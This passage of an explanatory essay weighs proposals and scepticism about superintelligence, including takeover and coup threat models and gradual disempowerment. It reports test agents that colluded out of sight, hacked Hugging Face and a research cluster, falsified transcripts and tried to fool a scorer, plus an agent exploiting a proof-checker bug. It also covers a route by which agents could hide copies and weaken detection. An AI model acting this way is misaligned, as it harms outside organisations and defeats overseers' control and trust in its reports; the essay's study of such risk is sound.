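$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If untrained predictors are grouped by the size of their errors, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is the most by which training could multiply the dangerous share in any group. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

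The inequality is easy to prove, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues think $R$ is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require many wrong safety estimates that all fit together, and that $C$ is small because nothing in the training points towards harm. Both claims are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, predicts that the design would have the same alignment failures as agents.

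Whether a very good Scientist AI would count as superintelligent depends on the task. It could probably beat 20,000 experts at designing a vaccine if people carried out the experiments it suggested. It couldn't negotiate a treaty, though it could advise the negotiators. It would come close to passing the half of Arbital's test that covers estimates, but not the half that covers plans, since it makes no plans of its own.

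A user could easily get plans out of it, however, by asking what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, doing it, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues describe this and acknowledge that a user might do it by accident. They propose having a second copy estimate the chance that an answer would cause harm, and withhold the answer if the chance is too high. That works only while someone keeps the second copy switched on, so they also want laws and treaties.

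### Meta's personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg's proposal would not limit a superintelligence's breadth or its ability to act independently. In his July 2025 letter for Meta, he criticised unnamed others in the industry who want superintelligence directed centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live "on a dole of its output". Meta would instead give everyone a superintelligence to direct as they liked. Each copy could still meet even the strictest definition of superintelligence, and a billion fairly capable copies could together exceed humanity's combined output even if no single copy met that definition.

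Meta has since released much of what he described. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent, launched in September, that works across a person's apps from its own secure virtual computer. Each user decides how much access it gets. In October Meta added two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full.

These models fit the letter less well. According to webindia123's *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models to advance personal superintelligence push* (2026), they can handle legal work, financial analysis and software development, the kind of valuable work that others supposedly wanted to automate. Meta could answer that the customer still directs the work. But Wonder was not available to "everyone" at launch. Meta offered it only through its developer interface and a product called Muse Code, and kept Wonder Full for Muse Code subscribers, as Keverenge (2026) reported in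 *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*.

Giving people access to superintelligence may not spread power if one company trains and runs it. Suppose Meta had enough hardware to run 100 million copies around the clock, rented 90% of it to a billion users and kept the rest. Each user would get a copy for about two hours a day, while Meta would have ten million copies working continuously on whatever it chose.

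Meta could also influence the users' own copies. Erler and Müller warn that a company might program an AI adviser to nudge people towards choices that suit the company or its business partners. Social Media Today reports that Muse connects to users' Facebook and Instagram profiles and will be able to help them buy things. If a small change in Muse's advice swayed one user in a hundred, ten million out of a billion users would decide differently, and hardly any of them would notice. This doesn't mean that Meta does so, but people would have to trust the company not to.

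Other companies can limit what a personal agent does too. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

Zuckerberg replies that people pursuing their own aspirations have always driven progress. This argument has some merit even if Meta owns the machines. A tenant with an excellent AI lawyer is in a better position against her landlord, whichever company runs the AI, but she is in a worse position if her dispute is with Meta, unless she can switch to a rival's AI. Several competing providers would therefore spread power better than a single provider with a billion users.

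Publishing the models would spread it further, because people could run them on their own hardware and Meta couldn't switch them off. Meta did this with its earlier Llama models. But it kept Muse Spark, the first of the new family, proprietary, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), although Zuckerberg promised that some later Muse models would be open source. He had already written in the letter that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, since superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. That worry is reasonable, because nobody could take a published model back from a user who wanted to build a weapon with it. Meta therefore can't fully give up central control without giving up one of its main means of preventing misuse.

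### Whether the limits would last

Suleyman admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely than the kind he proposes, and says that fixing this will take coordination between companies and governments. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to favour AI that acts more independently. Customers also push developers in this direction, since enough individually sensible requests will turn a limited system into an agent. For example, a hospital that trusts a system's diagnoses will want it to order the tests, then book the scans, then dispute claims with the insurer.

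Some narrow systems do stay narrow. Biologists who use AlphaFold, for example, don't want it to do unrelated tasks. But DeepMind's AlphaGo played only Go in 2016, and by the end of 2017 its successor AlphaZero could also learn chess and shogi.

It also matters how the developer imposes the limit. Some systems have no abilities outside their task. Deep Blue, for example, could not have given anyone medical advice. Others could do more if someone removed a restriction, including MAI-DxO and a Scientist AI that has learned how agents achieve their goals. An outside inspector could check that the restriction was still in place, but Microsoft alone decides what counts as a single domain.

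Even the inventors of Scientist AI intend to go beyond a system that only answers questions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the non-profit that Bengio founded to build it, describes agentic extensions as "precisely the directions of current research". Bengio and colleagues had already written in 2025 that they wanted to use the Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and that people might need one to defend themselves against a rogue system.

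Supporters' best reply to the worry about competition is that a limited system doesn't have to outcompete unlimited ones. If it delivered many of the benefits safely, governments might find it easier to agree on rules against building unlimited ones. It could also protect people in the meantime by checking what other companies' agents propose to do and blocking anything too dangerous.

However, Bengio and colleagues say that to do that job, the guard must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the frontier developers it wants to restrain, which spend billions of dollars. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt an existing frontier model as the guard,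 but such a model has already learned to imitate people, which the full design is supposed to avoid.

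## The view that the goal is confused or out of reach

Proposals to license, limit or ban superintelligence all assume that somebody could build it. Some sceptics think the word has no clear meaning, and others think superintelligence is too far off to plan for. They rely on three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so "far above human" doesn't describe anything definite. The second is that the growth needed to reach superintelligence will slow down. The third is that AI, however capable, will change the world only as fast as institutions adopt it.

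Dan Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that people who expect superintelligence soon also hold several claims at once. They expect that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will produce systems far more capable than the ablest people, and that those systems will transform the world almost immediately. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale, so a sceptic could accept every direction and still think the whole process will take a century.

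### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, as height can, though neither discusses this at length in his books. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in negotiation, and another scores 60 in both. The first has the higher average, but the second does if negotiation counts double, and nothing about the two systems determines which weighting is right.

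The same problem arises in ranking narrow systems, because a single scale mixes how well a system does a task with how many tasks it can do. Kurzweil described narrow AI as performing specific functions at human level or better. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that such a system still ranks below people on that scale, because it can do so few things.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, go further. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that people use tools and can absorb other intelligences into their own, so AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people working with its help. But this depends on people adding something. A grandmaster who relays a chess program's moves is working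 with its help, but she contributes nothing to choosing them.

The objection seriously weakens descriptions like that of the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagined a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Such a comparison needs a common scale, and the best-known candidate, Legg and Hutter's, depends on disputed weights. A definition based on tasks is safer, because a machine that beats everybody at everything ranks higher whatever the weights. The difficulty arises again only when the definition allows exceptions, because then someone has to decide which tasks matter. That makes superintelligence vague but not meaningless, just as health isn't a single quantity, yet a doctor can still tell that a marathon runner is healthier than a patient in intensive care.

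### Whether growth will slow

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to grant that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the further claim that AI will then improve itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

An intelligence explosion requires extremely fast growth. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Doubling every two years would still take twenty years. Most defenders of an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Something always stops a real quantity before it becomes infinite.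 In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026, but late in that year the population is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad gives five reasons to expect AI to slow down as well:

- An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and showing that such growth is physically possible isn't enough.
- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
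- A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster.
- Hardware runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- Performance grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, exponentially more computation has brought roughly linear gains.

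Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. In his example, a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that the example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when easy discoveries had yet to be made. Many people at least as intelligent as Turing also designed no computers, so the difference may reflect a talent for design rather than intelligence.

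Diminishing returns alone don't show that superintelligence is out of reach, however, because the supply of researchers might grow too. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes three times as much research as the last, and the first takes a year. If each doubling also lets a developer run four times as much AI research, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and in theory infinitely many fit into four years. If the problem gets harder at the same rate but each doubling only lets the developer run twice as much research, each takes half as long again as the one before, and the tenth takes 38 years.

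Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind think the supply of researchers could grow very fast. Chipmakers today need about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep improving chips at the old rate. A developer whose researchers were AIs could run twenty times as many within hours by pausing other work, or within weeks by installing more hardware. But this would increase only the amount of thinking, since the AIs would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

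*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to Thorstad and other philosophers, calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety. That seems right, since hardly any definition of superintelligence requires a thousandfold increase in anything. In the slower case above, five doublings take about 13 years and make the AI 32 times as capable as it was, which might be enough.

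### How fast institutions change

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument would hold even if superintelligence were a clear idea. By "normal technology" they mean something like electricity, which transformed the world but took decades. They separate invention (a new method) from innovation (a product that uses it) and adoption (somebody's decision to use the product). Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, add a later stage of adaptation. In programming, the invention was the language model, the innovation was code editors with AI built in, and adoption came when individuals made simple apps for themselves. Adaptation would be software tailored to each person.

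Each stage has its own speed limit. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged whole buildings around the motors. Medicine may be similar. In an interview summarized by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor gave the example that hospitals still want radiologists.

The two have since clarified how much they concede. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said "We're not AI skeptics" and compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution. He thinks the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and he doubts that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

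In September Anthropic published a chart of how far it had automated its own work, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near. Narayanan replied that delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process and making faster progress are different things. Many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code. They ship somewhat faster, he wrote, but it isn't clear that users are better off, and the companies still need engineers. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the ill-defined work between those tasks. People would remain the bottleneck, which he welcomes because it keeps them in control.

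This argument fits hospitals and law firms well, but it fits a frontier developer less well because the developer can adopt its own model the day training ends. Narayanan partly allows for this, since he treats a closed loop of self-improvement as the case in which people might lose control. AI can also affect organizations that haven't chosen to use it, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

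### What AI achieved in 2026

These claims were easier to defend in 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which works on such proofs. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

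The same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Genewein and colleagues list other results from that year, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down in finite time under an outside force.

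The Remote Labor Index tests more ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent achieved this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose about 16-fold in 13 months, but capability needn't have risen as much, because many projects may have been only just out of reach, so that a modest improvement was enough to complete them.

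In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. The forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

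*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, treats the prediction as already wrong or about to be. Strictly, the prediction has held so far, because the bots have tied the professionals but not beaten them. The bots may pass the professionals next year, or they may have reached a ceiling that nobody can get much above, because some events depend on accidents that can't be detected beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor expected such a ceiling, and a few more rounds should show whether it exists.

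| Sceptical claim | What the results do to it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence isn't one quantity | Leave it standing. The results are as uneven as the claim suggests |
| Growth will slow | Weaken the idea that progress has already stalled. They say little about what happens after several rounds of self-improvement |
| Institutions limit the effects | Barely test it. All three measure what AI can do, and none measures who uses it |

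The freelance result gives the last claim some support. A client who sends Fable a hundred projects gets about 41 acceptable ones, but doesn't know which. She has to check all hundred and then have a person do the rest.

AI is much better at some fields than others, which supports arguments by both sceptics of superintelligence and their opponents. Sceptics can argue that excellence in one field is a poor guide to performance in another. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can mark the answers and developers can train on the marks, but a peace treaty can't be marked that way. Their opponents can argue that a system doesn't have to be good at everything to be superhuman at something dangerous, such as hacking or AI research.

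### What might stop AI between AGI and superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues work for a developer, but take many of the sceptics' points seriously. They list seven possible obstacles on the way from AGI to ASI, each with something that might overcome it:

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new text | Simulations, and data that AI generates itself |
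| Money and resources | Spending, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient models |
| The current method | Large neural networks turn out not to be enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Many more AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI recombines human concepts but can't form new ones | Learning from the physical world, or large groups of AIs |
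| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above the human level | AI that writes and marks the tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead governments to cap progress | Competition between companies and countries |

The abstraction barrier comes closest to the view that AI is only a clever mimic. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only the science that came before Newton. Such a model seems highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without the ideas of calculus or universal gravitation. Demis Hassabis proposed a similar test, in which AI would have to find general relativity using only what Einstein knew. The mathematical results of 2026 don't pass this test, because the model answered questions that people had already asked. But very few human scientists would pass it either.

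The evaluation problem gives the first sceptical claim some support. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows how to build a practical test of *general* superhuman intelligence, as opposed to a collection of separate tasks. AI agents can also cheat on automated tests. In a simulated mathematics conference, an agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Some agents reported the cheating and staged a boycott, but others copied the trick, and a developer who looked only at the scores would have seen rapid progress.

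Each obstacle could hold AI back for years or merely slow it, and they call the size of each an open research question. They also don't know whether more computing power will keep producing more ability, or whether self-improvement will accelerate rapidly or die out.

Even if the best models stopped improving, AI would still have large effects. By one conservative estimate, the computing cost of a fixed job falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, so many individuals could afford work that only a few companies can pay for now.

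### Why sceptics still care about the aim

In September 2026, a day after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport responded with *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He regards recursive self-improvement as a way for developers to avoid the technical details, but he still wants the authorities to step in.

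But he argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about what they damage on the way. His example is the Hugging Face break-in. Millions of programmers use AI agents with few problems, but by his account OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released a great many agents with poor containment because it wanted a good result on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one finishes the course. He also says OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public may have played a part.

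The argument about negligence is the stronger half, and it holds without the other, because an experiment can be reckless whether or not its goal is real. His forecast is too confident. He doesn't name the missing innovations, and he points to game-playing programs, protein models and self-driving cars as evidence that the most impressive AI owes little to language models. That claim is harder to defend now that language models have begun settling open problems in mathematics. One of his readers objected that leading models had gone from under 2% early in the year to a complete solution of ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning puzzles without language. Another replied that benchmarks measure contained knowledge rather than raw intelligence.

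The goal of building superintelligence also influences investment. Alibaba's Eddie Wu, for example, presented his company's investment in AI as part of a path to ASI. If that goal is confused or out of reach, much of the investment may still pay for useful products, but investors who paid for a superintelligence will not get one.

*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises the story that superintelligence is inevitable and only its builders can keep everyone safe. O'Sullivan argues that this story helps the builders, because governments will turn to them for advice if they believe it. Émile Torres objects that nobody elected them. In September 2026 President Trump urged the United Nations to call frontier AI "super intelligence", and said that whoever wins it "wins". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that such language misdirects public concern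 and derails law and policy. If the word covers any leading model, a ban on superintelligence and a race to build it could both concern software people already use at work.

Sceptics disagree about what the law should do. Newport wants intervention aimed at a few companies and thinks the rest of AI research could carry on. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer to make society more resilient. Narayanan would still regulate fully closed-loop self-improvement, which he considers a better target than computing power or superintelligence. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that this isn't happening yet and that nobody should attempt it until it is safe.

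On any of these views, a developer's declared aim of building superintelligence creates few duties of its own. The developer wouldn't need a licence for superintelligence, but it would still have to tell its investors the truth, and inspectors should still check the systems it actually builds.

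## Would outperforming humanity mean power over it?

People who want a ban, a public mandate or state control mostly assume that a superintelligence or its owner would gain power over everyone else, while people who compare AI with electricity mostly doubt this. If the doubters are right, a developer that declares it will build superintelligence is planning something like a very good factory and needs roughly the same permissions.

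### From capability to power

Winning a war takes soldiers and fuel, but it also takes planning, weapon design, code-breaking and diplomacy, which are cognitive tasks. A system that beat all of humanity at these would also beat the Pentagon at them, because the Pentagon's staff are part of humanity. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, lists abilities that he thought would matter to an AI that wanted control:

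- improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
- hacking, to steal money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, including military technology

A system wouldn't need all of these at the start, because some of them can produce the others. An AI that was good only at AI research might build itself social skills.

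Skill alone doesn't win every contest. A decent club player can beat the best chess program if the program starts without its queen and both rooks. But people, unlike chess pieces, can change sides. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. When he took the Aztec capital two years later, tens of thousands of local allies were fighting beside him, and smallpox had also helped. A system that was better than any diplomat at finding allies and better than any thief at stealing money might soon gain the resources it lacked.

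Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win. They argue that this matters little, since an amateur who plays Stockfish can't predict its moves but can predict that he will lose. The comparison is fair, but people are sure Stockfish will win because it has played an enormous number of games, with the same pieces on both sides, and there is no such record of contests between a machine and a state.

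A government with a decisive strategic advantage might also choose not to use it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom contends that many of the restraints on people would not apply to a machine. For example, few people would bet everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it, because a second house is worth less to them than the first. An AI that valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last would take the bet if its chance of winning were 51%. This shows that some goals would make a machine bolder than a government, but not that any real system will have such goals.

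*Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. A group that released an engineered virus could kill millions of people without gaining power over anyone. So AI could be dangerous even if it could never rule the world.

### What a clever system would still lack

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) gives the fullest list of objections. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge, tools and institutions that others built over thousands of years, and he gets access to them through his job, legal rights and bank account.

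An AI can read much of the knowledge, but it gets the rest only if people allow it. Grace expected that AI systems might not own property, vote or earn wages, and that the proceeds of their work might go to their owners. Employers would also have a reason to prefer people for sensitive jobs, because nobody can yet check what an AI system really values.

Grace thinks people often confuse one mind with a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most gifted mathematicians. Anyone who expects a machine slightly cleverer than von Neumann to invent better weapons by itself is therefore underestimating the work required by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

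This is a strong objection if superintelligence means a system that outperforms any one person. It is much weaker against the DeepMind definition, which compares the system with tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Still, most of those hundred thousand people were building and running the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, not doing physics, and the plants took most of the money. A superintelligence could have finished the design sooner but would have had to wait for the plants.

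Grace also points out that cleverness doesn't give people much power over one another. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force. This evidence seems less relevant because people, unlike AI systems, can't be copied. Genewein and colleagues note that a copied AI keeps everything the original has learned, and that similar copies can keep pooling what they learn.

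Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Grace suggests that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer can't make one twice as good. She grants that contests are different, because a competitor gains by being better than its opponent, however good both already are. The limit on improving forks therefore offers no reassurance about wars. More hopefully, she suggests that opponents adapt, so that brilliant AI prosecutors meet brilliant AI defence lawyers and the courts carry on much as before.

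Genewein and colleagues write that ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It could not send signals faster than light or compute without energy, and it could not predict a system that nobody can measure precisely enough. They admit that we can't tell from such limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. We also can't tell whether an army could defeat an ASI, since armies face the same limits. The most useful limit for everyone else is probably that building things takes time. If a new weapon needs a factory that takes three years to build, other governments have that long to notice it.

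Rival systems might also hold each other in check, depending on how far apart they are. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer three months ahead of its nearest rival has about 1.8 times as much. If recursive self-improvement raised growth to a thousandfold a year, the same three months would give it 5.6 times as much. States have often coexisted with rivals nearly twice as strong, but coexistence would be much harder if the lead kept widening like this.

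A balance of power between AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect people, though. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were wary of each other's growing strength, and they kept the balance partly by dividing Poland among themselves.

Grace's broadest objection is that the same argument would apply to corporations. They are also more capable than any individual, pursue goals that differ from most people's and seek power, yet few people expect them to end humanity. She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and answers that this difference then has to be part of the argument about AI. It is easy to add, because a company staffed entirely by AI has no employees who might refuse an order, go on strike or call a journalist.

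### Who would end up with the power

If capability does bring power, the system itself might hold that power. Yudkowsky and Soares fear this outcome, which requires a system that acts on its own and pursues goals its owner doesn't share.

A superintelligence's owner might hold that power instead. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could let a few people seize power without the soldiers and officials whose help a coup normally needs. A head of state might openly replace staff with AI loyal to him personally. Insiders at a developer might train a hidden loyalty into models that armies and ministries later buy. Or a few people might keep exclusive access to a system much better at strategy and hacking than anyone else's.

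A system aligned only with its owner's intentions would make all this easier. A system that refuses certain orders no matter who gives them would be a useful safeguard, although the appeals court in the Anthropic case treated such refusals as a security risk. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power for him and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. The AI might therefore end up taking power itself.

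People might also lose influence without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. A shopper can buy coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because she can do useful work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

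They describe how this could change without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any system plotting:

1. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in most jobs, including management.
2. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't.
3. Money flows to whoever owns the AI, or to the AI systems themselves, and wages shrink.
4. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens.
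5. The companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but direct less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food and land. Suppose people direct 90% of spending and AI systems direct 10%, and people's spending grows by 2% a year while AI's grows by 20%. After thirty years, people spend 81% more than at the start but direct only about 6% of total spending. Most of them might not mind until they wanted something that AI systems were using, such as farmland.

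Norway is a partial counterexample. Its government has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and still answers to voters. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to teach in its schools and serve in its army. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, identifies another weakness in their assumption that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If half a country's workers lost their jobs within ten years, they would still have votes and might use them to stop the process.

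The outcomes need different kinds of AI, so which is likeliest depends partly on which definition of superintelligence a developer has in mind.

| Who ends up with power | What the AI must be able to do | Definitions that make it likelier | Would reliable obedience to its owner prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Act on its own and out-plan states | Those that compare it with large organisations or all humanity | Yes |
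| Its owner | Replace the people whose help a coup needs | The same ones, or total output, with millions of competent copies | No, it would help the owner |
| People lose influence gradually | Do most jobs better or more cheaply than people | Even the one-person definitions, and AGI may be enough | No |

Gradual disempowerment therefore doesn't require superintelligence, and a developer that stopped at AGI could still contribute to it. A system that only answers questions, like Bengio's Scientist AI, would be unlikely to take power itself, but its owner could ask it for advice on how to take power.

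Alex Sobel's bill and the second test in the Sanders summary define superintelligence by its ability to defeat a state or disempower humanity. Any system that meets these definitions has that power, so the only remaining question is whether anyone can build one. A campaigner who uses progress toward a task-based definition as evidence that such a system is coming skips the disputed step, which is whether outperforming humans at tasks would give a system power over them.

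### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. It ran tens of thousands of agents, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), and meant each to work alone. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three investigators. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

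According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Agents had begun sending each other unauthorised messages in May, during training, but OpenAI did not uncover the full extent of the activity until an alert on 19 July.

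The agents seem to have wanted to pass the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the work. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

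Parts of this fit the theory that capable systems will seek power whatever their goals are. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might help the group. Others risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. These agents were mostly copies of a single model, so their cooperation is little evidence of whether systems from rival companies would cooperate, but it is a reason to doubt that copies would keep watch on each other.

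Other findings point the other way. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, but the cases found were small tests of a trick meant for the scorer. The agents sometimes ignored each other's requests and got in each other's way. At least one refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Many stopped at the same moment on 12 July, when their runs ended for a reason the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

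Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that agents could keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, weaken the systems that might detect them, and recruit newer, more capable models. The company would meanwhile hand over more and more of its work, until the agents controlled both the company and the AI that governments and armies depend on.

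Her percentage mainly reflects what the agents were willing to do, and that willingness changed a lot in six months. Whether they could keep what they took is a separate question, since each later stage of her route requires people to keep supplying computers and delegating work, the kind of dependence Grace emphasised. Cotra says these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, though she thinks they could easily have fooled human investigators if they had tried.

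One reader of Cotra's post proposed a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and hid information because that helped. This may well be true, but it isn't very comforting, because an agent that took over a company to finish its task would still control the company.

The incident also bears on Grace's argument that taking over the universe is "entirely laughable" as a step towards almost any human goal, because it is so expensive and difficult. Breaking into a company would be a laughable way for a student to pass an exam, but the agents were good enough at hacking to find it worth trying. Taking over a country would be vastly harder, but the incident suggests that fewer plans are laughable as capability grows, and these agents were far from superintelligent by most definitions.

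The investigation's agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how the behaviour arose in training. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigators couldn't query the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. The investigators also relied on AI to read the transcripts, mostly a model that had played a minor part in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

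### What would help settle it

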